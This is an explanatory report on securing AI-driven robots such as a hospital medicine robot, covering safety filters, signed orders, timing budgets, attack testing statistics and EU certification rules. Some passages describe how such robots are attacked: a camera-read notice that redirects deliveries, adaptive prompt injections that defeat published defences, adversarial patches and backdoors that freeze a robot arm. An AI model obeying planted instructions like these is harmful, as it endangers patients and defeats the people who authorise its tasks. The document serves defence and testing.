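The medicine robot can compare its lidar with its wheel encoders. If the wheels have rolled 10 centimetres towards a wall but the lidar does not show the wall 10 centimetres closer, one of the sensors is wrong. When two distance sensors disagree, the robot should use the shorter distance, although this lets an attacker halt it by spoofing only one of them. With a third sensor, the robot can take a majority vote. The sensors should work on different physical principles so that one light source cannot fool them all. Even with these measures, combining sensor readings can be fragile. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 500 papers, identifies the fragility of sensor fusion as an overlooked challenge.

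### Filters for vision-language-action models

Two studies in 2026 added safety filters based on control barrier functions to existing vision-language-action models, without retraining them, to stop a robot arm from knocking into objects unrelated to its task. The filter in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) guards the gripper, wrist and forearm, while the one in *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) guards only the gripper end.

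| Test | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Task success without filter | Task success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal, simulation, average of six conditions | 65.6% | 27.3% | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Agarwal, real arm | 11 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| Park and colleagues, simulation, moving obstacles, average of four task sets | 76.3% | 26.9% | 69.4% | 69.1% |

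The filters' effect on task performance varies widely, although the average loss appears to be close to zero. In Park and colleagues' tests with moving obstacles, success fell from 86.5 to 66.5 per cent on one set of tasks and from 63.5 to 45.5 per cent on another, but rose from 48.5 to 78.5 per cent on a third. In Agarwal's simulations with stationary hazards, the share of runs in which the arm avoided the hazard but failed the task rose from 1.5 to 21.9 per cent.

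The remaining collision rates are far too high for a filter to be a person's only protection. Agarwal's simulated figures count any disturbance of more than a millimetre as a collision, but actual contact with the hazard still occurred in 13.2 per cent of runs, down from 53.9 per cent.

Other designs have similar limits. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) builds safety constraints into the process that generates movements, and reports 82.81 per cent collision avoidance and 81.62 per cent task success. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tested filters that learn from camera images. These filters reduced collisions, but collision rates remained high on two tasks. Filters given the exact positions of obstacles worked more reliably.

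The collisions in Agarwal's and Park's experiments were accidental, so the results are weak evidence about attacks. Park's filter could even help an attacker. It uses the model's internal attention to identify the object the arm is meant to approach, then stops treating that object as an obstacle. A hijacked model might direct its attention to a person's hand, and the filter would then stop treating the hand as an obstacle. This risk and the "predictive safety illusion" that Liu and colleagues describe are both reasons for a monitor to get its information from a source other than a learned model.

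### Choosing a safe state

The two filters also differ in what they do when they find no safe command. Park's triggers an emergency stop, while Agarwal's logs the problem and carries out the unfiltered command. A buyer should ask what a filter does in this situation, because it is most likely to arise when the danger is greatest.

Stopping is not always right either, so the designer has to choose a safe state for each machine and list the exceptions.

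| Machine | Default safe state | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine robot | Stop with the drawer locked | In a doorway or lift, creep to the nearest marked bay |
| Factory arm | Stop with brakes on and gripper closed | If the arm has trapped someone, let a worker release the brakes and push it away |
| Driverless taxi | Slow down and pull over | If someone may be under or beside the car, stay put |
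| Waterworks pump | Hand over to the conventional controller | If that fails too, let float switches start and stop the pump |
| Powered exoskeleton | Hold the joints steady | If power is running out, lower the wearer slowly to a seat |

The machine must be able to reach its safe state without the AI model or the network. Exceptions to the safe state make this harder because the machine has to recognise when they apply, possibly with the sensor that has just failed. Simple signals, such as a magnetic strip in the floor of each doorway, are therefore better than another camera.

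An attacker may also trigger the safe state on purpose. If all twelve robots halt at once, nobody gets hurt in the corridor, but the wards still need their medicines, so the hospital needs enough staff to carry the urgent ones by hand.

### Which instructions a model may act on

A robot can move safely and still do the wrong thing. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a hospital robot whose camera captures a notice redirecting all deliveries to another nurse station. The robot can drive there without breaking a speed limit or hitting anyone, so a safety filter allows the trip.

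The defence starts with a signed order from an authorised person. The order names the robot, package, destination, permitted area and time limit. Each input to the planner carries a label for its source, such as operator, camera or microphone. Only an operator or supervisor can change the destination, though the camera may still report an obstacle. The robot acts only if the action matches the order and passes a separate safety check.

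The researchers planted false instructions in 240 trials with two language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B. The models followed them in 109 trials, and the defence rejected all 109 resulting actions. In 11 hand-written cases, a safety check alone blocked none of the unauthorised actions.

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the software only has to compare each action with fixed entries in the order. The tests did not involve a robot or a simulator. The method also delays the robot when a notice is genuine, because the robot has to wait for a new order. If the order itself is wrong, the method still enforces it. If the fleet manager signs the orders, an intruder in that system can sign an order for a false delivery, so the pharmacist should sign orders on a separate device.

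### Training the model to resist deception

Developers can train a model on deceptive signs, odd lighting and demonstrations of careful movement. The training adds no delay while the robot is working, and a more reliable model needs the monitor less often.

However, such training cannot guarantee that a limit holds. Agarwal notes that training on collision-free demonstrations works only if the demonstrations represent the hazard. Park and colleagues add that safety training often treats safety as one goal among several instead of a firm constraint. An attacker can also search for a sign unlike anything in the training data. Better training is a good way to reduce failed deliveries, but it does not justify removing the scanner.

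### Protecting commands, software and identities

To avoid the shared key that Huang and colleagues found in robot dogs, a manufacturer should give each robot its own private key, stored in a chip that does not release it. The key also lets the robot prove its identity to the fleet manager.

To authenticate commands, the fleet manager and the robot can use a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag calculated from the message and a key they share. Nobody without the key can produce a valid tag. Each message also needs a counter and an expiry time. Otherwise an attacker could record a genuine "drive forward" command and replay it when a patient is in the way.

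Secure boot protects the software by checking the manufacturer's digital signature on each program before it starts. A small program that nobody can overwrite makes the first check, and each program then checks the next. The model file and safety settings need signatures too, because an attacker who can replace the model doesn't have to alter the program that runs it. The robot should also block old versions, which may have known flaws but still carry valid signatures.

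Network separation reduces the number of people who can try to attack the robots. The robots should accept connections only from the fleet manager, and the manufacturer's maintenance link should be open only during maintenance. Separation does not help if an intruder is already in the fleet manager.

All these measures depend on the keys staying secret, but keys can be stolen as early as set-up. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) describes how a doctored version of ROS 2's security tool can leak credentials while creating them.

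### What fits into a millisecond

A control loop that runs 1,000 times a second has 1,000 microseconds (µs) to complete each cycle. Suppose reading the sensors takes 200 µs, calculating the motor command 400 µs, checking the limits 100 µs and sending the result 100 µs. That leaves 200 µs for security and unexpected delays.

Das, Agendia and colleagues (2026), in *AMORT-V1*, timed security operations on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer. The operations included two types of signature designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. The table also has a figure from *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) for Ed25519, a common conventional signature, and one from *Cumulative Message Authentication Codes for Resource-Constrained IoT Networks* (2020) for the much weaker Arduino Uno. The comparison is rough because the test set-ups differed.

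| Operation | Typical time | Share of a 1 ms cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Create a MAC, Raspberry Pi 5 | 2.15 µs | 0.2% |
| Check an Ed25519 signature | 67 µs | 7% |
| Create an ML-DSA signature, Raspberry Pi 5 | 255 µs | 25% |
| Create a MAC, Arduino Uno | 786 µs | 79% |
| Create an SLH-DSA signature, Raspberry Pi 5 | 31,520 µs | About 32 whole cycles |

On the Raspberry Pi, creating and checking a MAC for a message in each direction would take less than 9 µs, which fits easily into the remaining 200 µs. An ML-DSA signature does not fit, and one in a hundred took longer than 860 µs. At 1,000 cycles a second, delays that long would occur ten times a second. On the Arduino, even a MAC takes too long.

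Middleware adds further delay. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) reports that, for small messages, ROS 2 adds up to 50 per cent to the delay of DDS, the message service beneath it. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) warns that combining ROS 2's own security with an encrypted network tunnel has the greatest overhead. *Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication* (Gambo, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that guaranteed delivery prevented lost messages in a prototype hospital system but increased the delay. This trade-off suits a delivery order better than a motor command, which is useless once a newer one exists.

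Measurements for electrical substations show the same difference between MACs and signatures. In *RTS-ABAC* (2026), adding a MAC to an access-control system lengthened the average round trip by less than 4 per cent. Ed25519 signatures made it nearly five times as long, which is too slow for the messages with the strictest deadlines.

Robots should use signatures rarely and MACs often. Das and colleagues' system sets up a new key at the start of each session, adds a MAC to every report and signs the reports in batches. Batches of 4,096 reports cut the time per report from 306 to 3.4 µs. However, a missing report can go unnoticed until the next signature, which could take about four seconds at 1,000 reports a second. An accident investigator also cannot use a MAC to prove who sent a message, because the sender and receiver both hold the key. The robot should therefore sign its own log at intervals.

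Checking the software itself takes far longer. Das and colleagues needed 0.4 seconds to calculate a fingerprint of a controller's 355 megabytes of software when the files were already in memory, and 8.4 seconds when they were not. At the slower rate, a 7-gigabyte model would take almost three minutes. The safety filters also take longer than a millisecond. Agarwal's takes up to 2.2 milliseconds in 99 per cent of cases, and Park's takes 49 milliseconds of a 50-millisecond cycle on a powerful workstation. The filters therefore have to run in a slower loop that plans movements, while the cap in the motor drive applies all the time.

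| When | What the robot checks |
|---|---|
| Every motor cycle (1 ms) | MAC, counter and age of the command; speed and force limits |
| Every planned movement (50 ms) | Safety filter; agreement between sensors |
| Every delivery | Signature on the order, destination, package and time limit |
| Every session | Identity of the fleet manager; new shared key |
| Every start-up or update | Signatures and version numbers of the software, settings and model |

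### Where a learned model may be relied on

ISO/IEC TR 5469, the 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, helps designers decide how far safety may depend on a learned model. It sorts uses of AI into four main levels, A to D, by how they relate to a safety function. The examples here are for the medicine robot.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Works inside the safety function | A learned model detects people and triggers the brakes |
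| B | Helps engineers develop the safety function | A model suggests scenes for testing the scanner |
| C | Works outside the safety function but can affect it | The planner can raise the speed that the scanner was designed for |
| D | Works outside the safety function and cannot affect it | The motor drive caps the speed whatever the planner commands |

Moving the speed limit into the motor drive therefore takes the planner from level C to level D, at least for collisions, without changing the model.

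The report also has three classes for the technology itself. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods to fill the gaps, and nobody has identified sufficient methods for Class III. A large vision-language-action model that detects people would probably be in Class III, so it should not be the only thing protecting them. The classes concern functional safety, so a good classification does not show that a model can resist an attacker.

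ISO/IEC TS 22440, the technical specification that succeeds TR 5469, is intended to set requirements, unlike the earlier report. A supplier that cites it should state which part and which edition or draft it followed.

A designer can still use a learned model for extra protection if the model can only make the machine more cautious. For example, a model that detects crutches could lower the robot's speed cap but never raise it above 1.4 m/s. If an attacker hid the crutches from the model, the normal cap and the scanner would still work. False alarms would slow deliveries, and anyone could slow the robots by putting up a picture of crutches.

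## Testing the machine against attack

A safeguard that looks sound in the design documents can still fail on the machine, so testers must attack the robot before it works among patients. They should start with the cheapest and least dangerous tests, to find and fix simple flaws that would waste time later. The robot should not drive freely until the last stage.

### Six stages

The first stage covers documents and settings. Testers compare the threat model with a real robot, look up each item in the software bill of materials, and check which ports are open, whether robots share a key and whether the motor drive caps the speed at 1.4 m/s. They may find a default password within minutes, but they can't tell whether a feature works as documented. No robot has to move during this stage, and the main danger is that someone changes a setting on a robot in service, so testers should have read-only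 access or a spare robot.

Vulnerability scans and fuzzing come next. A scanner compares open ports and software versions with lists of known flaws. Fuzzing sends the robot malformed messages, such as a route of negative length, and can find flaws that nobody has reported. Both methods tend to miss a correctly formatted command that raises the speed limit. Because a malformed message might start a motor, the robot should stand on blocks with its wheels off the floor and be on a network with no connection to the hospital's medical devices.

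Penetration testers then pursue a specific goal, such as changing the speed limit from the ward network. They can combine small flaws that a scanner would report separately. Their findings depend on their skill and time, so their failure to get in is weak evidence that nobody could. The test should include the manufacturer's cloud service, with the manufacturer's permission and preferably on a separate copy. Testers who reach other owners' robots, as happened with the lawnmower, should record the access and send no commands.

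Testers then attack the AI model in simulation, where they can try thousands of signs, lighting conditions and bed positions without endangering anyone. Li and colleagues list attacks on embodied AI by layer, from perception and planning to the robot's memory and tools, and testers can use the list to check their test plan for gaps. Testers can't use a simulator to find a danger that its developers left out, such as glare on a wet floor.

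In hardware-in-the-loop tests, engineers connect the robot's real computer and motor drive to simulated sensors and wheels. These tests can reveal timing problems, such as encryption that delays braking by 50 milliseconds, but not physical faults such as worn brakes or a dirty lens. To keep people safe, engineers disconnect the motors or run them unloaded behind a guard.

Finally, the complete robot drives in a closed corridor with foam dummies and empty medicine boxes. Testing at this stage can reveal failures between parts that passed separately. It is too slow to reveal rare failures, since a team may manage only a few dozen runs a day. One person should do nothing but watch the robot and hold a stop button that works independently of its software. The first runs should be slow, because at 0.5 m/s a 60-kilogram robot has only 7.5 joules of kinetic energy. After repairing any flaw found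 here, the team should repeat the relevant earlier tests.

Carmakers can run this last stage on public test sites. Mcity at the University of Michigan and K-City in Hwaseong, South Korea, have streets and junctions built for testing driverless cars away from ordinary traffic. A disused hospital ward with a working lift would suit the medicine robot better.

### What 300 clean trials are worth

Suppose an attack has probability p of succeeding on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate:

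p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the bound is just under 1 per cent. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, requires 29 clean trials for a bound of 10 per cent and 2,995 for 0.1 per cent. Many robot experiments are too small to support strong claims. The survey *Physical AI* puts the bound at 13.9 per cent after 20 clean trials and 5.8 per cent after 50.

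An attack success rate below 1 per cent can still be too high. If twelve robots each pass a misleading sign 40 times a day, a sign that works 1 per cent of the time will succeed about five times a day. Lower rates are also hard to detect. An attack that works once in 1,000 attempts has a 74 per cent chance of never succeeding in 300 trials.

One success in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent. If the manufacturer then repairs the flaw, the count has to start again, because the earlier trials tested a different version.

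Testers might reach 300 trials by driving past each of 12 posters 25 times, but repeated passes by the same poster are not independent trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes a standard correction, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per poster and ρ measures how similar the results for one poster are. Even a ρ of 0.1 reduces the 300 trials to the equivalent of about 88, which raises the bound to roughly 3.4 per cent. If every pass by the same poster gave the same result, the testers would have the equivalent of 12 trials and a bound of 22 per cent.

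The bound also applies only to the kind of attack the testers sampled. Three hundred trials with English posters, for example, don't measure how the machine responds to spoken commands from a loudspeaker. Kaur shows that a clean result puts no limit on harm in actual use unless there is some reason to think the tests resemble that use.

### Opponents who adapt

A real attacker can study the defence and keep changing the attack until it works, rather than picking posters at random from the testers' collection.

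In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences for language models. Their methods included automated searches, a language model trained to write better attacks, and a contest with more than 500 human participants. Against most of the defences, their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

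Two of the defences are meant to keep a model focused on its user's request, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, but an adaptive search raised the rate above 95 per cent for both. One successful injection presented the malicious action as a step the model had to complete before it could do the user's task. An attacker could similarly use a hospital notice to tell the robot that every delivery must first go to another station for checking.

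Those experiments used software without a body, but robot defences can fail in the same way. *VLAGuard* (2026) reports that a model with an earlier defence based on adversarial training failed 96.6 per cent of its tasks on average under an adaptive patch attack. The paper's own defence cut failures from 100 per cent to between 12.8 and 23.6 per cent on three sets of tasks, but the model still failed 51.4 per cent of the longest tasks.

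Some defences withstand attacks better than others. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) tested its defence against two adaptive attacks. When the attacker avoided disturbing the model's view of the robot's own body, the adversarial patch did about as little harm as random noise. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector also had difficulty evading it. These results are encouraging, but the defence's designers chose both attacks, and another team might devise a different one.

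A mathematical proof can cover attacks nobody has thought of, within stated limits. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) protects a robot against any patch up to a fixed size. The software masks different parts of the camera image in turn, using enough masks that at least one must hide the whole patch. It certifies a movement only if adding any second mask barely changes that movement. One of those second masks must hide the patch, so the certified movement must be close to one the model would produce with the patch hidden.

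The proof doesn't cover larger patches or false sounds, and a movement the model would have chosen without an attack can still be unsafe. The checks also take time. With nine masks, the model might have to run 90 times for one decision, which would be difficult in a 50-millisecond cycle.

Where there is no proof that the machine resists attack, the hospital needs testers who adapt their attacks to earlier results, and it should count their trials correctly. In Kaur's analysis, an expert who makes 100 attempts, each based on the last, has run one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different expert or a fresh automated search.

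A failed attack campaign can be strong evidence that a robot is secure if the testers break into vulnerable robots much more often than secure ones. If they break into 90 per cent of vulnerable robots and 10 per cent of acceptably secure ones, failure is nine times as likely with a secure robot as with a vulnerable one. If they break into 85 per cent of the secure robots too, failure is only one and a half times as likely. The hospital can check the testers' ability by including a robot with a known flaw. If they miss the flaw, their failure to break into the other robot is weak evidence that it is secure.

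### How well simulated results transfer

Several recent studies have measured the same attack or defence in simulation and on real robot arms.

| Attack or defence | Measure | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textured sphere, RDT model | Fall in task success | 31.4 points | 25.6 points |
| Textured sphere, Pi0 model | Fall in task success | 38.6 points | 31.8 points |
| Printed patch | Tasks failed | 24.75% | 42.5% |
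| Backdoor meant to freeze the arm | Trials in which the arm froze | 94% | 20% |
| Backdoor with a chosen task | Attacker's task completed | 48.2% | 50% |
| CertVLA defence against a patch | Task success | About 94% | 60% |

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the sphere in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*. They optimised its surface pattern in simulation, then 3D-printed it with a radius of 3 centimetres and placed it near a real two-armed robot. By their measure, the attack kept 81 to 82 per cent of its simulated effect over five tasks. But even without the sphere, the real robot completed fewer tasks than the simulated one. As a share of the tasks the robot would otherwise have completed, the loss was slightly larger in reality than in simulation, at 59 against 54 per cent for one model and 53 against 51 per cent for the other.

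The next three rows come from *AttackVLA* (2025), which tested all three attacks on the same type of model, though with different tasks in simulation and reality. The freezing backdoor lost most of its effect on the real arm. The patch seemed stronger there, but its measure counts every failed task, including failures the attack didn't cause. In trials of the third attack, the real arm completed only 60 per cent of its normal tasks even without the trigger. A test report should therefore always include results without an attack.

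CertVLA worked less well on a real robot arm than in simulation. An adversarial patch cut the arm's task success from 90 to 40 per cent, and CertVLA raised it only to 60 per cent.

*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) explains why attacks can weaken outside simulation. Real scenes have more clutter, camera noise and motion blur, and a real robot smooths its movements, which can partly compensate for a bad decision. Physical attacks can still be severe. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), an 18-centimetre printed square cut the robot's success rate from 72 to 12 per cent on one task and from 58 to 8 per cent on another. *ExecGap* (2026) tested a different patch on the same arm and AI models, and the success rate fell from 74 to 36 per cent. Each of these comparisons used 50 trials with the attack and 50 without it.

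An attack's success rate in simulation is a poor estimate of its success rate on a real robot, because there is no single conversion factor between the two. Simulation is better for finding promising attacks. Testers should then try the strongest attacks on the real robot, along with a random sample of the weaker ones in case some work better there.

### Choosing the pass marks

The team should set its pass marks before testing, because relaxing them is tempting once the results are in. Four measures are useful together and are shown here with invented pass marks for the medicine robot.

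| Measure | Pass mark | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | No sign diverts the robot in 300 independent trials | Whether a diversion hurts anyone |
| Harm rate | No collision with a dummy and no drawer opened without the right badge | Harms too rare to appear in the trials |
| Time to a safe state | The robot stops within 0.9 seconds of the scanner detecting someone, in every run | Whether that is a safe place to stop |
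| Useful work retained | At least 95 per cent of normal deliveries arrive on time | Resistance to attack |

A robot with a higher attack success rate can still cause less harm. For example, a robot that is diverted by signs in 20 per cent of trials but never hits anyone is safer than one that is diverted in only 2 per cent but hits a dummy each time. The studies of robot arms mostly measured failed tasks, so their figures are not injury rates, and neither are RoboJailBench's.

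When testers measure how long a robot takes to reach a safe state, the slowest run matters more than the average. Liu and colleagues also recommend measuring how long detection and recovery take, and watching the robot after the attack ends in case it has learned from the attack.

The protocol also calls for a record of what the robot predicted, what its safety check decided and what then happened. Testers can use this record to count how often the check approved an action that turned out to be unsafe. According to the survey, no public benchmark provides such records, so a buyer may have to require them by contract.

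One test has to measure useful work, because a robot that never leaves its charging station would pass the other three. The team should run this test with every safeguard switched on and count how often the safeguards block a harmless action.

*R-BED* recommends measuring what a safeguard contributes by running otherwise identical tests with it on and off. When the safeguard is the scanner, these tests should use simulation or dummies. Two safeguards also need to be tested together, because one attack may defeat both. If one fails in 10 per cent of attacks and the other in 20 per cent, both could fail in from zero to 10 per cent of attacks.

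### AI tools and the shelf life of a test

AI tools are making some of these tests much quicker. The AI hacking tool broke into three consumer robots in less than a working day, so repeating a penetration test after each major update is realistic. Attacks on models can also take fairly little time and computing power. Yang and colleagues optimised the pattern for their sphere in about a week on one graphics processor, using only the model's outputs.

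The robot and the staff who supervise it can still be expensive. An AI tool can report flaws that don't exist, so someone has to reproduce each one on the robot. The tests should also run on an isolated network with the robot's wheels raised, because the tool might try a motor command or use a stolen password to reach another owner's machine. Human attackers remain useful too. In a contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, participants found successful attacks in every scenario they tried.

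When testing gets cheaper, so does attacking, and a clean result stays useful for less time. A robot tested in January may be unchanged in June, but an attacker may have a better tool by then. The test report should therefore record the tool's version, the hours and computing power it used, what access the testers had and which known flaws it found. A hospital can then run a newer tool on the unchanged robot and see whether it finds anything the old one missed. KISA's planned penetration tests of robots would be more useful to buyers if the results included the same details.

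The robot's stopping distance and AI model need retesting after any change that requires a review of the threat model, such as laying a new floor covering or retraining the AI.

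## Certifying a machine that contains a learned model

Certificates let a buyer rely on checks that someone else has made, but those checks vary widely. One certificate may cover how a company develops software, and another how well a single chip resists attack. A robot whose maker holds both may still obey a misleading sign. No established certificate covers physical AI as a whole, so a hospital buying a medicine robot has to combine several kinds of evidence and understand how much assurance each provides.

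### What each route attests

| Route | Who checks | What the result covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's declaration | The maker | Its own claim that the product meets the law | No fixed expiry |
| Management system audit (ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001) | A certification body | The company's processes for information security or AI | Three years, with yearly checks |
| Common Criteria under the EU scheme, EUCC | A laboratory and a certification body | Listed security functions of one product version | Up to five years |
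| ISASecure | An accredited certification body | A development process, component or system under IEC 62443 | Three years for a development process |
| Singapore's consumer device label | The maker or a laboratory, depending on the level | Basic security measures, with penetration tests at the top level | Up to three years |
| Vehicle type approval | An authority | The carmaker's processes and one vehicle type | Up to three years for the company certificate |
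| Assurance case | An independent assessor | An argument that one system is acceptable in one stated use | As long as its assumptions hold |

A declaration is usually the cheapest option. It makes the manufacturer legally responsible for the claim, but nobody else checks it unless an authority investigates. In an audit, an outsider examines the company more than the product. ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, covers how a company manages its AI. A robot maker could be certified to that standard even if its model failed half its tests with deceptive signs, as long as staff recorded the failures and followed the procedure for handling them.

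A laboratory evaluation gives the buyer more information about the product, but the manufacturer helps decide what the evaluation covers. Under the Common Criteria, an international method for evaluating IT products, the manufacturer writes a "security target" that lists the functions to test, the threats they should resist and the assumptions about their surroundings. The laboratory then attacks the product at one of five levels, from AVA_VAN.1 for the weakest attacker to AVA_VAN.5 for the strongest.

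Certification against a security target works well for the chip that stores a robot's secret key, because the chip has few functions and rarely changes. But a security target for the whole robot could leave out the AI model, or assume that nobody puts misleading signs in the corridor, and the robot could still pass, so the buyer has to read the security target as well as the certificate.

ISASecure suits a factory's robot controller because it tests against IEC 62443. That standard is not legislation, as VicOne's *FCC, CRA, and IEC 62443* notes, so robot makers have to work out which parts apply to them and what evidence their customers expect. Consumer labels are simpler. The first of the four levels in Singapore's scheme covers little more than default passwords and software updates, the maker vouches for both, and a laboratory is involved only from the third level.

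Few of these routes have a fixed price or duration, because both depend on the product's complexity, the level of testing and how much evidence the manufacturer already has. Validity periods are easier to compare, but they may not show how long the results stay useful. A five-year certificate for a chip may stay useful for most of that time, while a new attack can make a test of an AI model obsolete within months.

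### UL 4600 and assurance cases

UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, is a model for using assurance cases. It covers the safety of driverless cars and other autonomous products. The manufacturer writes a safety case, which sets out its claims about the product, the argument for them and the evidence supporting each step. An independent assessor then checks the case against a long list of topics, including machine learning, maintenance and foreseeable misuse. The standard sets no minimum number of test miles and no maximum error rate.

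The manufacturer also has to choose measurements that would reveal a wrong assumption after launch. If a robot's safety case assumes that its scanner rarely has to trigger an emergency stop, the manufacturer should count the stops and investigate if they become frequent.

This approach suits learned models, which have no complete specification. The manufacturer can admit that the model will sometimes misread a scene and argue that other parts will prevent an injury. But UL 4600 mainly covers accidents. It expects a security plan but leaves the details to other standards, so a team that wants to cover attacks has to add its threat model and the results of its attack tests.

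An assurance case can also be persuasive and wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that its safety case was full of errors and that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A hospital should therefore ask the assessor to look for the weakest step in the argument and to test the robot as well as read about it.

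### The Cyber Resilience Act

From 11 December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) will apply to most hardware and software with a data connection. It excludes medical devices, type-approved vehicles, certified aviation products and marine equipment. A product's class under the act determines whether the manufacturer needs an outside body to assess the product.

| Class | Examples | How the maker shows conformity |
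|---|---|---|
| Default | Any product not on the lists, such as a delivery robot | It can assess the product itself |
| Important, class I | Operating systems, routers, smart door locks | It can assess the product itself only if it fully applies recognised standards, common specifications or a suitable EU certificate |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, hypervisors, tamper-resistant chips | An outside body assesses the product, or it gets a suitable EU certificate |
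| Critical | Smartcards, smart meter gateways | It gets an EU certificate if the Commission requires one; otherwise as for class II |

A product's class depends on its core functionality. In its FAQ on the CRA, the European Commission gives the example of a smartphone, which contains an operating system and often a password manager but is generally not classed as either. The medicine robot also contains an operating system, but its core functionality is carrying medicines. It therefore falls into the default class, so its maker can assess it without an outside body.

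The same rule can put a chip in a higher class than the robot that contains it. According to QIMA's *Navigating EU Cybersecurity Compliance for Connected Products*, a secure element that resists attack at AVA_VAN.4 may be a critical product, and a tamper-resistant chip at AVA_VAN.2 or 3 may be in class II.

The classes are a poor guide to physical danger. An internet-connected toy that talks or films is in class I, while a 60-kilogram robot that moves among patients is in the default class. The Commission can add categories to the lists, and one criterion is a significant risk to users' health or safety. Robots that work among the public would be a reasonable addition.

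When a manufacturer needs an outside body, called a notified body, it has two main options. In a type examination, the body studies the design documents, examines specimens of critical parts and carries out tests. Under full quality assurance, it approves and monitors the manufacturer's quality system. Under the CRA, the body's number appears beside the CE mark only for full quality assurance, so a buyer who sees it cannot assume that the body tested the product. The body may release its type examination report only with the manufacturer's consent, so a hospital that wants to read the report should make that consent a condition of purchase.

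Class I manufacturers can avoid an outside assessment only if the standards they need are ready, and a standard gives them a legal presumption of conformity only once the EU has listed it in its Official Journal. Poireault (2026), in *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*, reported that approval of 17 standards had begun in August. The first standard to support the CRA appeared on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, and more than 30 are being developed. The first sets general principles, and standards for particular types of product will follow. If those are late, class I manufacturers will have to compete for the notified bodies' time.

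A robot that is also machinery must go through two procedures, one under the CRA and one under the Machinery Regulation. The Commission explains in its answers that passing one does not automatically satisfy the other, although the evidence can overlap. The manufacturer can then cover both laws in a single declaration, so a buyer should check which laws it lists.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against attacks on the model through poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to make it fail. They can achieve robustness partly through backup or fail-safe plans, so a scanner that works independently of the model could help a robot meet that requirement. Article 15 doesn't set a maximum success rate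 for attacks.

The EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Union attributed the problem to delays in preparing standards and in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements. Cooley, a law firm, lists the old and new dates. With the CRA and the Machinery Regulation, the timetable now looks like this:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
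| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 (was 2 August 2026) | Article 15 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including some in critical infrastructure |
| 11 December 2027 | Main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 (was 2 August 2027) | Article 15 for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices |
| By 2 August 2028 | Matching AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation |

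A learned controller that acts as a safety component in a water supply would have to comply in December 2027. An AI model that guides a surgical robot could have until August 2028. Article 15 does not apply directly to AI in cars, and since the Omnibus it no longer applies directly to AI in machinery either. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the Commission to carry over Article 15 for machinery makers, along with rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

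As with the factory's grip-choosing model, whether the medicine robot's planner is high-risk depends largely on whether it is a safety component. Its maker could argue that the planner only automates deliveries, a purpose the Omnibus excludes, and that the scanner prevents injuries. That argument would be weak if the planner could raise its own speed limit, because a planner failure could then endanger patients.

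A high-risk system covered by both the CRA and the AI Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15 if it meets the CRA's requirements and the manufacturer's declaration demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. This does not cover accuracy or robustness. A manufacturer that tested its passwords and updates but never tested whether a deceptive sign could fool the model would have a weak basis for relying on this provision.

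### Standards for the security of AI

A certifier who wants to test the AI model can use general standards for AI security. ETSI EN 304 223 is the most suitable because it sets requirements. It builds on the technical specification TS 104 223, and its 13 principles cover an AI system's design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. A certifier could use it to check where the robot's training data came from, who can change the model and whether the developer tested the model against attacks.

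ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance on threats to AI systems, such as poisoned data and deceptive inputs. It can help an assessor find omissions in a threat model, but as guidance it contains little that a machine can be certified against. The same is true of NIST's cybersecurity profile for AI, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025. The profile applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI.

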